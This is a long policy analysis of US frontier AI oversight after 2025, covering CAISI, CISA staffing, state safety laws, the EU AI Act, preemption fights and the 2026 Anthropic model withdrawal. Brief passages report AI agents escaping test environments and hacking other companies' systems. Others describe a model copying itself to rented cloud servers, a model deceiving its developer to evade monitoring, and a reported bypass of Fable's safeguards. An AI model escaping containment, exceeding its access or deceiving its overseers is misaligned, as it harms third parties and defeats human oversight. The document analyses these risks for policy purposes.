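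The halt is weak evidence that the opportunity turn reduced the government's capacity, because the officials behind the halt wanted more attention to security. The Journal described the halt as part of a struggle in which Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sought more control over model testing, while the investor David Sacks warned that overzealous testing would slow innovation. OpenAI, which the turn was supposed to free from oversight, lobbied to preserve CAISI's power. A government that had kept the 2023 order might also have classified some findings once models could carry out serious cyberattacks.

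### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story based on reporting by The Information, attributes the plan to a White House official who complained of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November AP reported that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. AP's sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

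Critics of the arrangement told AP that political officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the non-profit Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to set policy. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. AP's sources described a reporting line but did not allege that anyone had changed a result. An informal reporting line is still harder to check than a formal one, because outsiders can't easily tell who approved or held back a report.

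The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is a documented example of what the critics fear. AP reported in October 2020 that the White House had placed two appointees with no public health background at the agency's Atlanta headquarters to watch its director and scientists. Earlier that year, the White House shelved the CDC's detailed guidelines for reopening during the pandemic. The comparison is imperfect because the 2020 appointees were political staff sent into a scientific agency, while the 2026 plan would bring officials from the testing agency into the White House. The CDC also had a long-standing duty to advise the public, which CAISI does not have.

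CAISI's independence gave it little influence. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, models that can find security flaws in software. CAISI appears to have tested the model days beforehand, but Transformer concluded that the agency's evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a contest among the president's advisers. Testing does little to help the government respond if it doesn't influence decisions, so moving CAISI's leaders closer to those advisers could make its warnings more effective, provided the leaders can still deliver unwelcome ones.

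### The agencies that would respond

CAISI mainly detects dangers. If someone used a frontier model to attack a power grid, the response would depend heavily on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend critical infrastructure. CISA has lost far more than CAISI. The administration has cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). As of June 2026, CISA had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by a further $700 million.

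A loss of one third is close to the 40% in the hypothetical office, and the departure of senior officials makes it worse because they would have trained the recruits. The effect on AI preparedness was visible in 2026. IFP, a think tank, found that CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it, while the White House hastily assembled a task force and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. A staff shortage may not explain why CISA lacked access, but an agency can't prepare infrastructure for a model it hasn't seen.

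The turn toward AI opportunity only partly explains the cuts at CISA. The administration was reducing the federal workforce generally, and it might have shrunk CISA even if it had kept every AI safety policy it inherited. The cuts matter equally for the government's preparedness whatever their cause, but most of the damage at CISA probably should not be counted as an effect of the change in AI policy.

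### Do the costs of neglect arrive late?

Those who hold the higher-risk view can also argue that agencies lose people and expertise during periods of light oversight, and that the loss becomes apparent only when something goes wrong. Three cases outside AI support parts of this argument.

In April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and oil flowed for 87 days. The Minerals Management Service regulated the safety of offshore drilling and also collected the government's income from it. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that, under presidents of both parties, the regulator's resources and expertise had fallen behind as companies moved into deeper water. This fits the argument well, since the danger grew while the capacity to oversee it did not. But unlike CAISI, which cannot refuse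 a release, the Minerals Management Service could refuse a drilling permit. Better-staffed inspectors also might not have caught the decisions by BP and its contractors that led directly to the blowout.

The White House's pandemic office is a closer match in form. President Obama's staff set up a directorate for global health security after the Ebola epidemic of 2014–16. In May 2018, about a year and a half before Covid-19 appeared, Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, dissolved it and merged its work into another directorate. Beth Cameron, who had led the office, later argued that closing it slowed the American response. Tim Morrison, who led the merged directorate, replied that its staff and work had continued. Their dispute is hard to settle because other parts of the government failed too, including the CDC, which sent states a faulty test in February 2020. The case is also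 mixed evidence for CAISI, because Cameron complained that the president had lost a dedicated team of experts close to him, which is a reason to want AI testers in the White House.

Britain's experience with pandemics shows that serious government preparation can fail. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's official risk register from 2008 to 2020 (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*). Officials planned for it but did not anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms. Defenders of the turn toward AI opportunity can cite this case, because a larger AI institute in 2024 might also have hired and equipped itself for the wrong tests. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told AP that earlier methods checked only an agent's final result, such as whether it had booked the right flight, and so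 missed serious mistakes along the way.

The risk that early testing methods will be poor is a better reason not to write specific tests into law than not to employ testers. Experienced staff are the most likely to notice that a method has stopped working, as CAISI's own work on cheating suggests. The British failure came from planning too narrowly, and having fewer planners would not have helped.

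People remember Deepwater Horizon and the pandemic office because disasters followed, and they forget the agencies that shrank without any visible consequence. These cases show that light oversight can lead to delayed harm, but not how often it does, or how much harm a weaker CAISI or CISA would cause. A fair test would compare the rate of disasters across all periods of light oversight with the rate under stricter rules.

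### What an AI crisis would require

Whether the losses matter also depends on what the government would need to do. Mengesha and colleagues ask which government capabilities would help across many crises, without predicting which one will come. One of their examples is an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Someone would have to detect it, an agency would have to take charge, and officials would need legal power to make the cloud provider shut it down.

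They sorted their scenarios into biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and concentration of power. For each capability they asked whether it would apply, whether a government could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. The results are provisional, because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, rated none more than twice, and did the scoring themselves instead of asking a panel of experts.

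Coordinating institutions and acting jointly with other countries were useful in the widest range of scenarios. The ability to contain an AI system, for instance by stopping its deployment, was useful less often but was more likely to decide the outcome. Most capabilities had to be prepared in advance. Existing institutions could improvise part of the response to biological and cyber crises, but they were much less able to do so for a loss of control over AI.

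If this pattern holds, the cuts at CISA are the clearest loss, because they weakened existing capacity that the government would need immediately in a cyber crisis. The turnover at CAISI and the struggle over who runs it hurt the government's ability to coordinate, which it would need in almost any crisis. The government never had a tested way to contain an escaped model, so the turn toward AI opportunity could not have removed one.

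In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a gap in any one of them would make the whole response fail. If one part of the response is already missing, weakening another doesn't change the result today. But it leaves a later government with more to rebuild before the response can work at all, and a year lost in 2025 could do serious harm if such a crisis comes soon after.

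## Did state and European rules fill the federal gap?

State and European rules have replaced much of what was lost when the 2023 order was revoked, and in several respects they require more of frontier developers than Biden did. California has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026, New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027, and the European Union has imposed its own duties since August 2025. But these rules don't give American officials advance notice of large training runs, which was one of the main things lost with the order. The state laws have also been insecure, because the administration and some members of Congress tried several times to override them.

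### What frontier developers must now do

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold Biden used. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

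A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for these risks, what it does when it finds them and how it protects unreleased model weights. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

The developer must also comply with its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it still decides what to promise. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards. SB 53 therefore makes it risky for a company to abandon a safety policy quietly, but the company can still weaken the policy, for example by dropping a test, if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

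Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the amendments brought it closer to California's law. But New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, and it will set up an office with rulemaking power in its Department of Financial Services. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the third such state law. It uses the same core template as the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the earlier laws, which rely on developers to report their own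 compliance.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how to do this. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

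| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Incident reports | Independent audit | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, section 4.2 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; owners of very large clusters | Report training plans, weight security and red-team results to the Commerce Department | None | None | $10,000 and a year in prison, under the Defense Production Act | One survey in January 2024; revoked January 2025 |
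| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a framework; publish test summaries; report to the state on internal use | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | None | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Much as in California; file with a new state office | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
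| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Much as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers above 10^25 FLOP that place models on the EU market | Notify the Commission; test models; reduce risks; secure weights | Two to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |

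The EU's and California's rules differ more in their penalties than in the duties they impose. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of revenue, in California. Even if it were fined for several violations at once, a large developer could treat California's fines as a minor expense.

### What the rules leave out

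None of these laws requires approval before release. In California, a developer can publish its safety summary on the day it launches the model. Signatories to the European code send the Commission a report before launch but don't have to wait for an answer. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model once it is on the market, but these state laws give officials no such power.

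The state laws cover models that a company uses only internally, which matters because a model could escape control before anyone releases it. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk, normally every three months. Illinois requires similar summaries, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The European duties mostly apply to models on the market, so they are weaker on internal use.

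California's definition of an incident is a more serious flaw. Under SB 53, a developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control of the model, only if it leads to death or injury. The July 2025 version of the bill had required developers to report stolen weights whether or not anyone was hurt. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Early warning depends on reports of near misses, and lawmakers removed many of them from the reporting duty. The European code is stricter and requires developers to report serious security breaches, including theft of weights, within five days.

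The enforcers also differ in what they can check. SB 53 sends incident reports to an emergency office and leaves lawsuits to the attorney general, but provides neither with staff who can test a model. BillTrack50 notes that New York will charge developers to help pay for its new office, though this funding doesn't ensure that the office will hire technical experts. Illinois leaves much of the checking to private auditors. The European Commission's AI Office has technical staff and can evaluate a model itself. It is the closest equivalent to CAISI among these enforcers, and it has legal powers that CAISI lacks.

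It is too early to judge how strictly officials will enforce these rules. As of December 2026, the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, and the Commission had gained its power to fine these developers only four months earlier. SB 53 had applied for eleven months, but California keeps incident reports confidential, and its annual anonymised summaries begin in January 2027.

### Would the states have acted without the turn?

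The campaign for state rules began before the opportunity turn. In 2024, while the 2023 order was in force, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much stricter bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk, and created a state board to oversee them. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. A developer whose model caused serious harm could have owed 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

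Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. But he agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he appointed a group of experts to propose a better approach.

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*, 13 days before Trump revoked the 2023 order. He later expanded it to cover developers' transparency, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes, and drew on the report Newsom's experts published in June. In his statement to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that July, Wiener traced the bill to the veto of SB 1047, the experts' report and growing evidence of severe risks, but did not mention the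 revocation.

Newsom's reasons for supporting state AI legislation changed little. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that when he signed the bill in September 2025, he defended California's role "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". His 2024 veto message had suggested that a California-only approach might be justified, "especially absent federal action by Congress". Congress had passed no such law under Biden or Trump, so this reason for state legislation did not depend on the 2025 turn.

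The turn may still have made the case for state rules more persuasive. In his veto message, Newsom had cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks as an example of progress. That was harder to do once the administration had shifted the institute's focus. Anthropic said it would prefer federal rules but supported SB 53 because "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". New York's bill is harder to separate from the turn, since its sponsors introduced it on 5 March 2025, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The EU had adopted its act before Trump returned to office.

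California would probably have passed something like SB 53 even if the 2023 order had continued, and developers would then have faced both the state law and the federal reporting duty. If so, the law should not be counted as a benefit of the turn that offsets some of its harm. It still makes the loss of the federal duty less serious, because some of the federal reports would have repeated what companies now publish or send to California.

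### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state law with federal law, which is called preemption. The first attempt to do this for AI failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

Trump then turned to executive action. His order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous". On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information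 Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued at each step that neither a president nor an agency can override state laws alone. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted in late November that none of these measures was a statute.

In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft House bill that would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, the leading developers would have faced audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

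The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Most state AI law would be unaffected, but those three subjects are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill would therefore block new state legislation of the kind most relevant to catastrophic risk.

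The November elections made the state laws more likely to survive. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and on 19 November Trahan proposed a federal floor that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. Trump could still veto any bill that passed.

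### Did the threat of preemption weaken state bills?

The final versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act are much weaker than earlier ones, but there is little evidence that federal pressure caused this. Between July and September 2025, California's legislators dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The Assembly committee attributes the changes to "opposition concerns", and the opponents it lists are business groups. The U.S. Senate had defeated the moratorium that summer and Trump's order was still three months away, so preemption was a fairly distant threat.

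The timing in New York is more consistent with federal pressure. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the legislature had approved fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed the act eight days after Trump's December order, on the understanding that lawmakers would later make the changes she wanted. Those changes cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. However, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) attributes her proposals to lobbying by the technology industry.

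Preemption may still have had an indirect effect. MultiState (2025) suggested that similar laws in two large states might better withstand a federal challenge, which gave New York a reason to copy California's text. But industry lobbying gave it another reason to do so, because California's law was milder.

Colorado retreated most clearly. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over its 2024 AI Act, and before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that EPIC said removed important safety and testing requirements. The 2024 act mainly concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so its loss has little effect on catastrophic risk. More relevant is a Utah bill on frontier AI, which *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, withdrew in 2026 but plans to bring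 back. The withdrawal would be good evidence of a chilling effect if federal pressure caused it, but Keith gives no reason.

Illinois is the best evidence that federal threats did not deter state AI legislation. Nearly seven months after Trump's order, the state enacted the audit requirement that California had dropped. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists sponsors from both parties, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the law allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Federal threats may still have kept other legislators from introducing bills, but those cases would be hard to detect.

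### Do differing state rules add cost without safety?

Supporters of preemption argue that following many different state rules makes companies spend more on lawyers without making their products safer. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said on the panel Keith covered that states could define AI products differently, and that the costs would fall especially hard on small businesses. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

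The argument is weaker against the frontier laws than against state AI laws in general. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315 as part of an emerging patchwork, but Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common model taking shape. For developers, the second description is more accurate. The three laws share most definitions and thresholds, and few small businesses can afford to train a model above 10^26 FLOP. A developer that meets the shortest reporting deadline will meet the others too. California can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports.

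Critics are right that a second or third copy of the same document adds little safety. New York did add faster reporting and a dedicated office, and Illinois added audits, but a fourth state that only copied the text would mostly add paperwork.

A stronger argument for federal law is that states lack some of the necessary means. A state emergency office can't negotiate with China or use classified knowledge of nuclear weapons to test a model. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that in November 2026 the National Governors Association proposed that the federal government oversee national and international risks, while states govern AI in areas they already oversee. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, also wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he calls three years "a lifetime in AI"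 and objects to barring states from acting for that long.

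## Did the federal government stay out of frontier AI after 2025?

The federal government did not stay out of frontier AI. While the states were writing their laws, the Trump administration went from leaving frontier developers alone to deciding, for 18 days in June 2026, who could use two of Anthropic's models. Biden's 2023 order had not given officials that power. But the Trump administration's other measures in 2026 were almost all voluntary, and the most detailed one covered only cyberattacks.

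### From Mythos to the June order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company held back its general release. A $100 million programme called Project Glasswing gave selected companies access to Mythos so that they could repair their systems first. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), those companies reportedly found thousands of flaws in widely used software.

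*The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) recounts that the administration blocked an expansion of Glasswing on 30 April. This limited access to a dangerous tool, but it also kept the tool from some people who would have used it for defence. In May CAISI reached its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

The White House had meanwhile drafted an order under which developers could give the government early access to their models. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, and the White House had invited leading AI executives to the ceremony. Hours beforehand, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, passed on Silicon Valley's objections by phone. Trump cancelled the signing, saying the order got in the way of America's lead over China. On 29 May Lee concluded that federal AI safety regulation was on "indefinite hold".

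Trump signed a nearly identical order four days later. The only substantive difference Davis Wright Tremaine found was that the government would get up to 30 days of early access instead of up to 90.

### How the June order works

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify based on classified tests of how well they can carry out cyberattacks. The director must first consult other officials. The NSA, the Treasury and CISA must jointly develop the tests. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, although Davis Wright Tremaine expected CAISI's experts to play a meaningful part.

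A participating developer first asks the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If the model qualifies, the developer can give officials access up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom it can choose together with the government. Those partners would typically get the model before the public does, so officials could have access for more than 30 days before a public launch. But the developer could also give officials access only a week before the planned partner release, or not at all.

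Testing for ability avoids one weakness of the 2023 order, whose compute threshold was only a rough proxy for danger. But the new test is much narrower. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, whereas Biden's definition included biological weapons and the evasion of human control. The CAISI agreements partly make up for this, since they also cover biological and chemical dangers. Because the new test is classified, a company also can't run it to find out whether its model qualifies, as it could by counting training compute under Biden's order.

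Trump also stated that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. That clause stops officials from treating the order itself as a licensing power, but it doesn't remove licensing powers that Congress has granted elsewhere. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were two versions of the same model. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with safeguards against misuse, and offered Mythos, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a limited group. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either version, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

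The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards that would let attackers use the model for hacking. According to Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein (2026) relays in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the method, and officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Anthropic refused and that the directive was a last resort.

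In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. It said that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that no safeguard in the industry is perfect, so a government that withdrew a model over a narrow failure would have to stop nearly every new release. Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute.

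The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately notify a single company that a particular export now requires a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

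The legal basis was doubtful. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One concerns military-intelligence users from listed countries such as Russia and China, but the ban applied to people from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Both require an export, and it is unclear whether using a model counts as one, because the user receives answers but never the weights. The department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

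Commerce could reply that access gradually transfers the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a very large number of Claude's answers. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing, since companies are allowed to give foreign employees in the US ordinary compiled software, even though a patient engineer could work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein, by contrast, thought the government's authority was plausible. The rules also cover information needed to develop or use controlled goods, including hacking tools, and some of a model's answers might contain such information. But he pointed out that export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, which was why the House had passed a bill in January to extend them to it.

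As part of the turn toward AI opportunity, Trump's Commerce Department had also removed a possible legal basis in May 2025, when it rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have put the weights of advanced models on the export control list. The rule would have helped only a little in this case, since Anthropic's weights never left its servers and ordinary users had no access to them.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Three days later the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reported in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for these and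 future models. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. His wording suggests licensing, which Trump's order had disclaimed less than a month earlier.

### OpenAI's launch and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had its next model, GPT-5.6, ready in the same weeks. At the government's request, it delayed the full public launch and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI may have agreed with the request or thought refusing was too risky two weeks after the Fable directive. Davis Wright Tremaine had warned earlier in June that officials might use voluntary reviews to extract concessions.

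*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of the month, executives at frontier companies were telling Politico that this ad hoc oversight did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. Their companies had products to sell, and some of the industry had paid to elect Trump on the promise that he would leave it alone. Their complaint is good evidence that the intervention was unpredictable and costly for business, but weak evidence about whether it made a catastrophe more or less likely.

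The voluntary framework that Trump had ordered was supposed to make reviews of frontier models more regular. Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that in late July it was still unclear how the reviews would work or whether they would be truly voluntary. The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details by the morning of 4 August, when officials were due to brief them. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished.

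Three people connected with the order told Axios that the framework covers closed models and exempts open-source ones, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). If so, the government would not review the models that nobody can recall after release. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so they had little chance to comment.

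The administration carried out another part of the June order more openly. On 14 July it launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which AI companies, infrastructure operators and agencies can coordinate finding and repairing software flaws. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) notes that the clearinghouse is not based on any new law. GOLD EAGLE is the measure that could most directly reduce harm from a model like Mythos, because attackers can't exploit a repaired flaw, whichever model they use.

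### The Accord and the task forces

Over the summer, AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked into other companies' systems. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for more government oversight. Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to Republic World's *Tech Leaders Urge AI Oversight As Washington Divides On Regulation*.

On 29 September, about two weeks later, he signed the White House Accord with the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business. The accord is voluntary and is 308 words long by the count in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). The companies promised to monitor their own progress with internal teams and to have independent auditors check whether their systems work as intended. They also promised to work to keep their systems from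 hacking into others "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

The Accord closely resembles the pledges that Biden obtained from many of the same companies in July 2023. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, identifies one way it goes further, a commitment to place outside experts inside the development process who can raise the alarm. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told Sanger that Biden's team knew pledges would not be enough, so it followed them with an executive order. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the Accord was "no substitute for hard law".

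On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal policy. (An order of 29 September had told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".) The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) adds that it will examine how companies report AI-related hacks and other incidents, as well as how the government could respond better with its existing powers. That could lead to a new reporting system. But Clayton said he worried that "the risk of not being first is high", which was also the government's reasoning in 2025.

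On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate prosecutions of people and foreign states that misuse AI. It absorbed the department's earlier AI task force. A department official said the department would press companies to maintain internal safeguards over how their systems behave, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) concludes that the task force's impact remains to be seen. Prosecutors mostly act after a crime, so the task force can deter misuse but is poorly placed to catch a dangerous model before release.

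### How much legal force did these steps have?

| Step | What developers had to do | If a developer refused | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, section 4.2 | Report training plans, weight security and test results | Fine or prison, but it could still release the model | Defense Production Act |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | Nothing; they may offer early access | No penalty | The president's authority over agencies |
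| Directive of 12 June 2026 | Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use two models | Breach of export control law | Export Control Reform Act, in a new and disputed use |
| GPT-5.6 launch, June 2026 | OpenAI limited access when the government asked | Unknown | No public order |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Keep voluntary promises on monitoring and audits | No penalty | None |
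| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Nothing | Not applicable | The president's authority over agencies |

The 2023 order had more legal force than any industry-wide measure from 2026, because it made reporting compulsory, while the June order and the Accord require nothing. The Los Angeles Times judged in October that the country was further from governing AI than it had been a few years before, which is correct with respect to standing federal rules.

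The federal government did not stay out of frontier AI after 2025. A government directive forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that the company said hundreds of millions of people had access to, and Biden never did anything comparable. The threat of a second directive may also make developers more willing to take part in voluntary reviews. That leverage is fragile because it depends on a reading of export law that a court could reject. It also applies poorly to a model that a company uses only internally or whose weights are already public.

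None of the 2026 steps restored the regular reports on training plans and weight security. Anthropic's promises to Lutnick come closest, but they bind one company at most and may not be enforceable. The Accord's promise of independent audits could become enforceable under California's SB 53. A large developer that wrote that promise into its published framework would be legally required to keep it.

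### Was the turn reversible?

People who hold the little-change view can point out that the administration reversed itself quickly once it saw a danger. The June order came exactly eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. If even a government that disliked regulation responded that fast, a period of light oversight might do little lasting harm.

But the reversal depended on Anthropic, which discovered the danger, announced it and withheld the model while officials argued, though no federal rule required it to. If another company had built the same model and released it in April, an order in June would have come too late. Cyberattack skills are also unusually easy to demonstrate safely, since a tester can show a flaw in a program without harming anyone. A model's ability to help spread a disease or escape human control may not become obvious before it does damage.

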